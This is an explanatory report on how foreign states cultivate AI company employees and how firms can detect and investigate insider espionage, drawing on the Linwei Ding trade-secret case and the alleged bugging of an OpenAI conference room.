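An engineer knows she is under pressure if police in Chengdu have visited her father, but most people whom a foreign service is cultivating don't realize it. Cultivation means gradually building a relationship before asking for secrets. A new friend, some flattering invitations and a little extra income may seem like ordinary good luck to the employee.

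The company sees little of a foreign state's effort to cultivate an employee. Contact might start on LinkedIn one evening, move to WeChat on a personal phone and continue over dinner at a conference in Singapore, all without touching the company's network. The company's systems may record a day of leave or a lunch in the calendar, but these look ordinary and usually break no rule.

AI researchers also receive many legitimate approaches from headhunters, investors and journalists. Firms that connect investors with specialists pay hundreds of dollars for an hour-long call. Such offers are routine for a chip designer in San Jose, even though they would alarm a clerk in a defence ministry.

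In the Defense Department's studies of Americans caught spying since 1947, most had volunteered rather than been recruited. A company that looks only for outsiders cultivating its employees will miss these volunteers.

### Fake consultancies, talent programmes and invitations

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) is the US agency that warns companies and universities about foreign spying. Between April 2025 and April 2026, it published four bulletins on how foreign governments obtain technology and recruit people. They covered universities, technology start-ups, the online targeting of current and former officials, and "non-traditional collectors", meaning people such as students and businesspeople who gather information without being intelligence officers.

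Official warnings repeatedly mention fake consultancies. In August 2025, NCSC's *Safeguarding Academia* described a South Korean consulting firm, a front for China's army, that had advertised for American semiconductor experts to work for unnamed clients at more than $300 an hour. Genuine firms also pay such fees and often keep the client's name from the expert, so neither the fee nor the secrecy would have shown that this one was fake.

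Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, pleaded guilty in Washington in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. He had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs, about 90% of them, by his account, from American military and government staff with security clearances. He passed the promising ones to a Chinese intelligence contact. He also paid some Americans to write reports, which he said were for clients in Asia.

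The first report a foreign service requests is usually harmless. Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, warned that foreign services start by asking for a research paper or a policy analysis and only later ask for classified or proprietary information, according to Steptoe. An AI engineer might first summarise published work on training efficiency, and by the third paper be explaining why her employer's last training run failed. Rozhavsky also said that foreign services now use AI to create fake personas to make contact. AI has largely removed the clumsy English that used to be a useful warning sign.

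In June 2026, American authorities seized websites that posed as consulting companies. Prosecutors alleged that the fake companies persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information, according to *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the allegation is true, the method has worked even on people the government trained to expect it.

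In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles that it said were used to recruit for China's Ministry of State Security.

Most of these warnings concern officials, contractors and academics, so it is unclear how often the same firms write to AI company staff. But NCSC lists AI among the fields in which China tries to recruit American experts, and an AI engineer's profile is as easy to find as an official's.

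Talent programmes recruit more openly. A government or institution invites scientists to bring their expertise to its country in return for a salary, research money or housing. NCSC gives the example of a Chinese recruitment centre that offered an expert at a US government laboratory $550,000 a year in research funding. Joining such a programme isn't illegal in itself, but the programme can use the application to collect secrets. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study from a Washington technology policy think tank, describes Yu Long, who worked at an aerospace company's research centre. The programme asked him for documents to prove the claims in his application, and the documents came from his employer.

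A foreign intelligence service can use an invitation to speak to start cultivating an employee. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk, and he received $3,500 and his travel expenses. One of his hosts, who claimed to work for a science association, was Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. Xu later asked him for technical information about jet engines. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022.

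Foreign intelligence services still operate in person, including inside the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of a green-card holder from Oregon and a visitor from China, both accused of working for the Chinese government without notifying the Attorney General (*Justice Department Charges Two Individuals with Acting as Agents of the PRC*, 2025). The department said the arrests had disrupted a network run by China's Ministry of State Security.

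Some approaches are threats. NCSC describes a Chinese student in Boston who received a nine-month prison sentence in 2024 for stalking and threatening another Chinese student over pro-democracy fliers. The stalker threatened to alert China's security services so that they could target her family. The same threat could make an engineer hand over code, though that case did not involve trade secrets.

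### Contact reporting without penalty

AI companies don't publish how many approaches they uncover or how they find them, so any ranking of methods relies on individual cases, government experience and a few studies of similar problems. On that evidence, contact reporting achieves the most for the effort, because it uses what employees already know and takes little work beyond reading the reports.

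A rule that covers every foreign contact would bury the security team at a company where half the researchers grew up abroad. It would also teach staff to ignore the rule. A shorter list works better:

- an offer of money for information or opinions about the company's work
- a new acquaintance who keeps returning to unpublished research, or to which colleagues are unhappy
- an invitation abroad at someone else's expense
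- a request to keep a professional contact secret
- any threat or pressure, including pressure on relatives

The company should promise that nobody will be punished for the contact itself, or for having already accepted a fee or a dinner, if they report it promptly. It can't extend the promise to someone who has handed over secrets, and it can't protect anyone from prosecution. It should state both limits in writing.

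The best evidence for removing penalties comes from aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional, non-criminal violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally won't impose a penalty. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Employees may find reporting harder than pilots do, because the report could concern a friend or lover and they may feel foolish.

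The main public example at an AI company is still the Google engineer who reported the woman from a New York gym, and one case isn't enough to tell how often reporting works.

If an engineer reports an odd email and hears nothing for three weeks, she won't bother to report the next one. The security team should reply within a day or two, even if only to say that the sender appears genuine.

Contact reporting doesn't catch an employee who has decided to help a foreign state. It can still be useful later, because if the employee gives a false answer to a direct question about outside work, the company has a clear breach to act on.

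### Travel briefings and training

A travel briefing takes about 15 minutes. Before a conference, someone at the company explains who may approach the employee and which devices to leave behind, and asks to see the slides for any talk. Afterwards, the company asks every traveller whether a stranger seemed to know a lot about them, and whether anyone offered them work or asked to stay in touch on a different app.

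There is little public evidence that briefings prevent recruitment, and the case for them is mostly practical. A debriefing prompts people to report things they would otherwise forget, while they still have the business cards they collected. A briefing before the Nanjing trip could have warned the GE engineer that hosts who pay for a talk may also want something else. But a company can brief only the travellers it knows about, and a foreign service can just as easily meet someone on a family holiday. A company can reasonably ask people on its most sensitive projects about private trips to a few countries, but asking all employees would be excessive.

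Employees who travel may take company devices and files with them. Ritti (2026) reported in *US feds say trade secrets with security implications stolen, accessed from Iran* that a grand jury had indicted three Iranian engineers in Silicon Valley accused of stealing trade secrets from Google. Lending travellers a nearly empty laptop reduces this risk, whatever their nationality or intentions.

Training is cheap, but much of it achieves very little. The best comparison is with training against phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving away passwords. Researchers followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing. The failure rate was less than two percentage points lower among employees who received training than among the others. People who finished interactive lessons did better, though they may have been more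 careful to begin with.

Cultivation is harder to simulate than phishing, and a company that tested its staff with fake romantic partners could justifiably be sued. It can instead train them with real examples, such as by showing a research team the $300-an-hour offer alongside a genuine message from an expert network and asking them to tell the two apart. They will probably struggle, and should learn to report such messages rather than trust their ability to judge them. The company can then count how many people report approaches in the following months, which is a better measure than quiz scores.

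### Warnings from colleagues

Colleagues notice things a logging system misses, such as a sudden interest in another team's work or an account of a weekend that changes with each telling. Defense Department researchers who studied this kind of reporting in 2005 found that supervisors and co-workers would report behaviour with an obvious connection to security but were reluctant to report a colleague's debts, drinking or marital problems. Companies should therefore ask employees to report specific acts, such as copying files for no apparent reason or asking someone else to scan a badge.

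A correct warning doesn't always lead to action. In 1996, a colleague of Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported a suspicion that she was working for Cuba. A security officer interviewed her, found nothing he could act on and dropped the matter, but he kept his notes, which proved useful four years later. In 2001, the FBI arrested Montes, who had been spying for Cuba.

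Colleagues also report people they dislike or who seem foreign to them. The reporting form should ask what the person did and when, and leave no space for general impressions. If one ethnic group accounts for most of the reports but hardly any of the confirmed problems, the reports reflect staff prejudice and the company should change the training.

### A person whom executives can't overrule

The methods above fail if the person at risk is in charge of the people who would investigate. A company can therefore appoint one person who may open an inquiry into anyone, including the chief executive, and who reports to a board committee. Executives shouldn't be able to dismiss this person or cut their budget. The company has to pay one more senior salary and accept some embarrassment.

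Wirecard, a German payments company, is a severe case. Its chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, fled in 2020 as the company collapsed in a fraud scandal. According to an investigation by Der Spiegel and other outlets, a girlfriend had introduced him in 2014 to a man with links to Russian military intelligence. British prosecutors later showed that he had directed a ring of Bulgarian spies for Russia. Marsalek was one of the most powerful people at Wirecard, and he used private investigators against the company's critics.

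No comparable case exists in which an independent security chief caught a compromised executive, so the evidence for this method is mainly the damage done without it. *The Executive Blind Spot in Corporate Counterintelligence* (Bosch, 2026) reported in November that boards are paying more attention now that Nvidia is investigating whether foreign intelligence targeted its chief executive. Someone outside the security team should also review which staff records the independent security chief opens.

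### Matching outside events with internal telemetry

The most expensive method is to compare an employee's activities outside the company with the company's own records. An analyst might learn that an employee has registered a company abroad or appears in a conference programme under a different job title, and then check what the employee copied that month. This takes people who can read foreign registers and news, logs that go back far enough, and a lawyer to approve the search.

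Comparing records has also caught some of the most damaging American spies. In the early 1990s CIA investigators compared Aldrich Ames's bank deposits with the dates of his lunches with a Soviet diplomat, which he had reported to his superiors as part of his job. He deposited $9,000 the day after a lunch on 17 May 1985. Investigators found Montes in a similar way. In 2000 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban spy and knew that the person had visited the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in July 1996. The officer who had interviewed Montes searched travel records and found her name.

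A company has no access to records of bank deposits or secret reports about Cuban spies, so it can expect to learn less from outside information than an agency does. Some useful information is public, however. When officials publish the web addresses of fake consultancies, the company can search its email for them in an afternoon. It can also check official company registers for the names of staff in its most sensitive roles, if it has told them it does this.

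### Why most alerts are wrong

Many companies would rather buy software that scores every employee than hire people who read Chinese company registers. Such screening has the same problem as the polygraph. Because so few employees are working for a foreign state, even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly innocent people.

Suppose a foreign service is cultivating 5 of a company's 5,000 employees, and a screening system catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The system will flag 4 of the 5, along with about 50 of the other 4,995 employees, so only about 7% of its flags will be correct. These figures are illustrative, and 1% is a generous assumption for software that tries to detect something as vague as cultivation.

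A second check on the 54 people helps a great deal if a mistake in the first check doesn't make a mistake in the second more likely.

| Checks | Cultivated employees flagged | Other employees flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| First check, then an independent second check with the same accuracy | 3.2 | 0.5 | 86% |
| First check, then a second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |

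Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before any check, the odds that a given employee is one of the 5 are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. The system flags a cultivated employee 80 times as often as it flags anyone else (80% divided by 1%), so a flag raises the odds to 80 to 999. An independent second flag multiplies them by 80 again, to 6,400 to 999. But if the company requires both flags, it overlooks 1.8 of the 5 on average, instead of 1.

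Checks are rarely independent because most react to the same habits. An employee who visits her parents in Taipei may send messages in Chinese and log in at odd hours while she is away. One system may flag the travel and another the logins, but both flags come from the same family visit. An analyst who knows about the first flag will also tend to interpret the second in light of it. The checks can miss the same people too. If a careful contact reaches the employee only on her personal phone, an email filter and a file monitor will both miss the communication, however accurate each one is.

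A report from a colleague who doesn't know about the flag is much closer to being independent, as is an FBI warning based on evidence from abroad. One honest contact report may be more useful than a third piece of software.

False alarms become a bigger problem if the threat is rarer or the screening more frequent. With only 1 cultivated employee among the 5,000, fewer than 2% of flags would be right. If the system ran every month and made new mistakes each time, it would produce about 600 false alarms a year. A company can manage that many if each flag leads only to a ten-minute check of the travel calendar. If it interviewed an innocent employee each time, it couldn't expect the others to keep reporting strange encounters.

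### How Google missed Linwei Ding, and then found him

Linwei Ding's case is the most detailed public record of what an AI company's telemetry can and can't detect. Ding worked on software for the data centres that train Google's AI models. The dates in the table come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), and some details come from the trial, which The Wire China covered at length.

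| Date | What Ding did | What Google recorded or noticed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Began talking to a recruiter in China on WeChat | Nothing |
| 21 May 2022 | Started uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account | Logs recorded the uploads, but nobody noticed them |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become technology chief of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, for about $14,800 a month | Nothing |
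| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Stayed in China and, from December, met investors for Rongshu | Unclear |
| 2 May 2023 | Finished this series of uploads, more than 1,000 files in all | Logs recorded them |
| 30 May 2023 | Applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, on behalf of his own company, Zhisuan | Nothing |
| 19 August 2023 | Uploaded a product video from his work computer for MiraclePlus | Logs recorded the upload, and a MiraclePlus executive viewing the video three days later |
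| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing for five weeks |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, from China, to a second personal account | Google detected the upload |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge in California while he was in China | Badge records put him in the office; a camera recorded the colleague |
| 8 December 2023 | Told a Google investigator that he wasn't leaving, and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential files | The investigator closed the case |
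| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Nothing |
| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | His manager received the email |
| 29 December 2023 | | Google learned of the Beijing presentation, locked his laptop, searched the logs and found the earlier uploads |

For 21 months before the first upload, the evidence of contact consisted of WeChat messages and job interviews, which Google couldn't see. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal network and suggested that he tell the start-up's engineers about it. Ding replied that it would be better to talk when he got back. He added that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job.

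Google did have a record of the uploads, because it logged transfers to personal accounts, and it used both software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. Ding copied the material in a way that helped him avoid immediate detection. His lawyers argued at trial that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets to people who needed them for their work. If the defence was even partly right, that broad access helps explain why nobody noticed, since opening a widely available file isn't suspicious.

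The best chance to catch Ding earlier came on 8 December. Google had noticed 66 files going to his personal account, and because some contained information about employees, it worried that he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, called him at 9am California time. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. Ding was in Beijing, where it was 1am, but Google's badge records placed him in a Californian office that day.

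Google had an alert for this kind of contradiction. It compared the location of an employee's login with the door where their badge had last been used, and notified the security team if the two didn't match. It is unclear whether the alert went off or whether Fuller saw the badge records. A search of Ding's full upload history would also have revealed more than 1,000 files.

It would be unfair to judge Fuller only by what came out later. At a company of Google's size, many people must send themselves files they shouldn't, and nearly all of them are keeping samples of their work or planning an ordinary move to a competitor. But once an employee has broken the rule, checking the rest of his uploads takes little effort and doesn't require suspecting a foreign state.

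Google relied instead on his signature. ITIF describes an earlier case where this also failed. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, signed a statement when she left in 2017 that she had kept no confidential information. She had kept some, and a jury later convicted her of economic espionage. Asking for such a statement is still worthwhile because a written lie is useful evidence in court, but the company can't tell from it whether the employee kept any files.

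Ding booked his one-way ticket six days after the interview. In December he also downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own laptop, Courthouse News reported in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The interview may have led him to act sooner.

A tip about a presentation in Beijing finally exposed Ding. He had advertised his experience with Google's computing platform there, and MiraclePlus had published a summary naming him the next day. Once Google heard about the presentation, it almost immediately connected it with its own logs, which it had kept for at least 19 months. If Google had deleted its logs after 90 days, investigators would have found only the latest uploads.

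Contact reporting wouldn't have caught Ding, who had good reason to keep quiet, but a colleague might have. The colleague, a former intern of Ding's according to Bloomberg Government, knew that Ding was away while his badge showed him at work, and admitted this when Google asked. Prosecutors said Ding also downloaded a voice-changing program, which few engineers need for their job, to his work laptop the day after he impersonated a Google vice-president in an email to MiraclePlus.

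### What the court made of the Chinese connection

On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for three hours, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The government said he had taken 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, of which about 2,400 contained trade secrets.

To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued before the trial that no foreign state had sponsored him, but Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the law didn't require state sponsorship, Courthouse News reported in 2025. Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme and his talks with possible state-owned customers.

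On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria threw out Ding's seven convictions for espionage but upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A large part of the reason was that Ding had taken the files by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state customers came from that autumn. Chhabria found that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

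Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year in prison, less a day, and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution for its losses, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The US government continued to treat the case as more than an ordinary theft, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. His own company was among them, and he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

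The FBI had Ding's devices and accounts, and prosecutors had his WeChat messages, but they still couldn't prove that he meant to help the Chinese state when he took the files. Google had much less information in December 2023. A security team that waited for evidence that a foreign government was involved before looking into a second job, a false badge record or a personal cloud account would usually act too late.

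## Running an internal investigation

An investigation often starts with a contradiction, such as a badge opening a door in California while its owner's laptop is in Beijing. The security team can investigate without knowing whether a foreign state is involved. The team has to decide early how much to do in secret, because many measures that protect the company's files also warn the suspect.

The steps overlap in practice, and an urgent case can go through all of them in a week.

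| Step | Reason to wait | Reason to act | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Many alerts turn out to be innocent within a day | The person may be about to leave | Nobody can name the act that started the case, only a feeling about the person |
| Choosing who knows | Each extra person may talk | The team lacks someone who can read the logs | The suspect's habits change just after a meeting about the case |
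| Putting a lawyer in charge | Trivial alerts don't need one | The team wants to read messages or interview someone | Investigators email each other guesses about guilt |
| Preserving evidence | Taking a laptop reveals the case | Systems delete old logs automatically | The logs have a gap on the days that matter |
| Reducing access | A sudden loss of access is a warning | Each day offers another chance to copy files | The suspect asks why a folder has disappeared |
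| Watching the premises | Cameras also film innocent colleagues | The suspect may return to the scene only once | Weeks of footage add nothing new |
| Interview | The company can surprise someone only once | An innocent person may be able to explain everything | The suspect's account contains only facts that the interviewer supplied |
| Decision | Forensic results are still to come | A suspended employee's reputation suffers while colleagues guess | The written reasons would look weak if the suspect had a different nationality |

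### The first day

To decide whether an alert deserves an investigation, the team can write down two or three explanations and what the records would look like if each were true. If an engineer copied a thousand files on a Sunday night, he may have been stealing them, backing up a laptop that was due for replacement, or running a script that copies files every week. The IT department would have a record of the replacement, and the logs would show the same copying on earlier Sundays if it was the script. An investigator can check both in an hour without speaking to anyone who knows him.

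If neither explanation fits, the investigator should look at the engineer's older records before closing the case. Google closed its first inquiry into Linwei Ding without doing this.

Five or six people are usually enough to run a case: an investigator, a lawyer, someone who can retrieve logs, someone from human resources and an executive who can order changes to access. The team can often wait to tell the suspect's manager, who may be a friend of the suspect or may be involved. If the suspect works in security or IT and might be able to open the case file, the company should use an outside forensic firm. At an AI company, a suspect could also discover the investigation by asking an internal AI model, if it can search calendars, tickets and documents. The team should therefore keep its notes where the model can't read them.

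A lawyer should lead any case that might end in dismissal or prosecution. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers in confidence so that the company can get legal advice. The privilege protects the conversation but not the facts, so a court can still demand the logs. A consultant's report may not be protected either. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach, partly because the bank already had a contract with the forensic firm and would have wanted a similar report even without the threat of a lawsuit.

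The lawyer also has to be willing to refuse requests, because an investigator who has spent two weeks reading someone's messages will usually want to read more.

Preserving evidence comes before nearly everything else, and the company can do much of it without the suspect noticing. It can stop automatic deletion for a whole department, copy mailboxes on the server and save the badge records. For a laptop, a specialist makes an exact copy of the disk and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Each person who handles the original signs a log. If the company finds a physical device, someone should photograph it in place before moving it, and nobody should plug it in to see what it does. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the law can apply even before the investigation begins.

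### Cutting off access or watching for longer

In December 2015, Twitter's managers quickly confronted Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, about looking at users' private data, took his laptop and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. Prosecutors eventually charged him with passing users' information to Saudi officials, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. Twitter had stopped him from searching any more of its users' data, but the FBI lost its chance to arrest him.

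Cutting off access doesn't recover what someone has already taken. Google revoked an engineer's access in August 2023 after its systems detected suspicious activity, and she signed a statement that she hadn't shared confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors allege that she and her husband then looked up how to delete messages, and that she later photographed trade secrets on the screen of the computer he used for his job at another company. The charges against her and two other engineers include obstruction of justice, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

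Watching a suspect for longer can reveal accomplices, prove intent or clear the person. In 2001, the FBI spent months watching Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, hoping to catch her meeting a Cuban officer. When she was due to start a temporary job that would have given her access to more secrets, her agency's director froze all such moves so that she wouldn't feel singled out. After the attacks of 11 September, she was about to see plans for the war in Afghanistan. Waiting had become too dangerous, so the FBI arrested her on 21 September without having caught her meeting an officer.

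A company should ask similar questions, although it has less to gain from waiting.

| Question | Cut off access if | Keep watching if |
|---|---|---|
| What could the person take next? | Model weights, or other secrets that the company can't change or replace | Decoys, or information that will soon be out of date |
| Can the company limit the damage unnoticed? | The suspect runs the systems in question | A change for the whole team would hide the reason |
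| Would the company see another theft in time to stop it? | The suspect could photograph a screen | Someone on duty would get an alert and could block the transfer |
| Is the person about to leave? | There is a resignation or a one-way ticket | There is no sign of it |
| What does the company still need to find out? | Only things it can't discover, such as who is paying | Which of several people did it, or whether there are more devices |
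| Is an agency watching too? | No | Yes, and it wants the person left in place |

Once a company knows who took something and how, it seldom gains much by continuing to watch the suspect. The FBI might follow the suspect to a meeting and identify the other person, but a company's security team would mostly collect more evidence of what the suspect does at work. So unless an agency is involved, a company should normally stop watching as soon as it has identified the person and looked for other damage.

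If someone with access to model weights comes under serious suspicion, the company should remove that access the same day, even if the suspect notices, because it can't undo the theft of a model as it can change a stolen password or product plan. It can leave the suspect's access to the calendar and ordinary documents in place.

The company can reduce access without singling anyone out. It can reset everyone's credentials, call a routine review of the whole team's permissions, replace a batch of laptops and keep the old ones, or move sensitive meetings to another building.

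The risk of waiting adds up. If the chance of a serious loss is 1% each day, it is about 7% over a week and about 26% over a month. The team should therefore write down in advance which events would end the monitoring, such as a large download or a flight booking, and name someone who can cut off access at any hour.

Surveillance on company premises also needs limits. A camera aimed at one television for a week is much easier to justify than cameras in every office. In California, cameras shouldn't record sound, because of the state's all-party consent rule.

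### The interview

The company should remove the suspect's remaining access as the interview starts, so that they can't delete files from a phone during a break, and have someone collect the laptop. One person should ask questions and another should take notes. The interview should be in person. Google questioned Ding remotely without realising that he was in Beijing.

A lawyer conducting the interview should first explain that the lawyer represents the company, not the employee, and that the company may decide to give the answers to the government. Without that warning, the employee may later argue that the lawyer seemed to represent them both, and try to keep the conversation secret.

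There is experimental support for holding back evidence at the start of an interview, although interviewers often want to begin by showing the suspect their best evidence. In 2006 Maria Hartwig and colleagues in Sweden had police trainees interview 82 students, some of whom had carried out a mock theft. Trainees who had learned to ask for a full account before revealing the evidence correctly judged whether a student was lying in about 85% of cases, compared with 56% for the others. Students in an experiment have little to lose, so the difference may be smaller in a real case. But an innocent employee will often mention an awkward fact unprompted, such as a visit to the room where the theft took place, while a guilty one has a reason to leave it out.

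Pressure can produce false confessions. Investigators at the American car-parts chain AutoZone questioned an employee, Joaquin Robles, for hours about a missing $820, and he confessed to stealing it. In fact, the bank had made a mistake. A jury awarded him $7.5 million in punitive damages, which the courts later cut sharply. An investigator should check any confession against details that only the person responsible could know.

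The company shouldn't offer not to go to the police if the employee returns the files and resigns. California's professional rules forbid lawyers to threaten criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute, and accepting something valuable in return for hiding a crime can be a crime. If the FBI might want to watch the employee, the company should speak to the FBI before interviewing them.

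### Clearing, warning, dismissing or referring

An investigation can have more than one of these outcomes. If a fake consultancy has befriended an engineer who told it nothing secret, the company can clear the engineer and report the consultancy.

After clearing an employee, the company should restore their access, delete private material it no longer needs and record why the suspicion was wrong. It should also remove the case from any system that scores employees, or the next analyst may treat the old investigation as evidence. If the employee knows about the investigation, the company should tell them clearly that it is over. It should make sure they don't keep losing interesting projects because of the old suspicion.

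A warning is appropriate for an employee who broke a rule for an ordinary reason, such as sending files home because they wanted to finish work there. But the employee's explanation may be false. Checking the same records again later, on a date the employee doesn't know, would catch some of those cases.

Dismissal requires evidence that the employee broke a rule, but not that the employee is a spy. The dismissal letter should name the rule. Even where an employer has promised to dismiss people only for good cause, it doesn't have to prove in court that the misconduct took place. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that the employer needs only to have reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith, after an appropriate investigation that gave the employee a chance to respond, even if that conclusion turns out to be wrong.

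But an employee dismissed from one AI company over a suspicious transfer could be working at another within a month. The new employer may not learn why the person was dismissed, because many American companies fear defamation claims and disclose only a former employee's job title and dates.

A company can refer a case to the FBI on reasonable suspicion, without proof. Ideally it should do so before dismissing or interviewing anyone, since either step alerts the suspect.

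### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research and business plans. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), they also briefed government officials there. The thumb-sized device was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The Department of Justice said OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September.

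The room had no camera at the time. Tucker reported that footage from elsewhere in the office showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on the product team, near the room nearly a dozen times in September. Alfozan had no authority to enter it. The criminal complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where the leadership sat. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), from a site that tracks AI incidents, dates those questions from 17 August to 16 September.

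This evidence justified an investigation but not a dismissal, because people walk past rooms in their own office and a fairly new employee may ask where those rooms are.

OpenAI then installed a hidden camera. On 5 October, according to the complaint, it filmed Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, he allegedly left a bag unattended in a different room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder similar to the first. Together, the footage and the bag were far stronger evidence than anything OpenAI had on 30 September. OpenAI was lucky to find the bag, because a security team can't count on a suspect leaving his identification with the evidence.

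OpenAI says its AI models helped it identify the device and trace it to the employee, Tucker reported. It hasn't explained how. One possible clue is in the complaint, which cites prompts from a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used the account to ask about building a continuous recorder, listening to it live and encrypting its memory card. On 27 and 28 September, before anyone had found the device, prompts from the account included the device's MAC address, a unique number that identifies a piece of network hardware. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) noted that the Justice Department hadn't said whether Alfozan's wife faced charges.

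The department hasn't named the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI had the prompts on its own servers and could have searched for the number, which few other employers could do. But OpenAI would then have been looking through its customers' conversations to investigate its own staff, and customers might reasonably object. If the chatbot belonged to another company, the FBI would probably have needed a warrant for the prompts.

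OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him the same day, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article that draws on The Wall Street Journal. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reported that his family also had one-way tickets.

The date of the referral isn't public, and it could matter at trial. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply if OpenAI opened the bag on its own initiative, but it might if the FBI asked for the search.

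Watching the room seems to have been the right decision. OpenAI still needed to learn who had planted the recorder and whether there were others, and it could protect itself by holding meetings elsewhere. In five days it got footage of a suspect and a second device. Waiting another week could have been a serious mistake, because the suspect might have left the country.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI lost any documents because it waited. In October the company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reported in late November that prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. Both statements could be true, since the files may not have included any of these. The public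 accounts don't establish whether the alleged copying happened before or after OpenAI found the recorder.

### What prosecutors have charged and what they have only alleged

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one crime, using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he worked for anyone. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

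The claims about Saudi Arabia come mainly from the argument over bail. Prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact on WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the royal was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a planned AI initiative. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", meaning he agreed.

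The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay Alfozan's entire bail, which Magistrate Judge Alex Tse said seemed "like a blank check". On 19 October, Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he wouldn't appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

Prosecutors also pointed to the departure of Alfozan's wife and son soon after the arrest. They said that the Saudi government had bought the original tickets and that, after that flight was cancelled, a Saudi military official bought them business-class seats. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* also reported the allegation about the business-class seats. Alfozan's lawyer replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, 凤凰网 reported.

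None of this would be illegal in itself. A government that wants to build an AI industry has good reason to recruit its own citizens from OpenAI, and many consulates help citizens arrested abroad. But the messages are also consistent with espionage.

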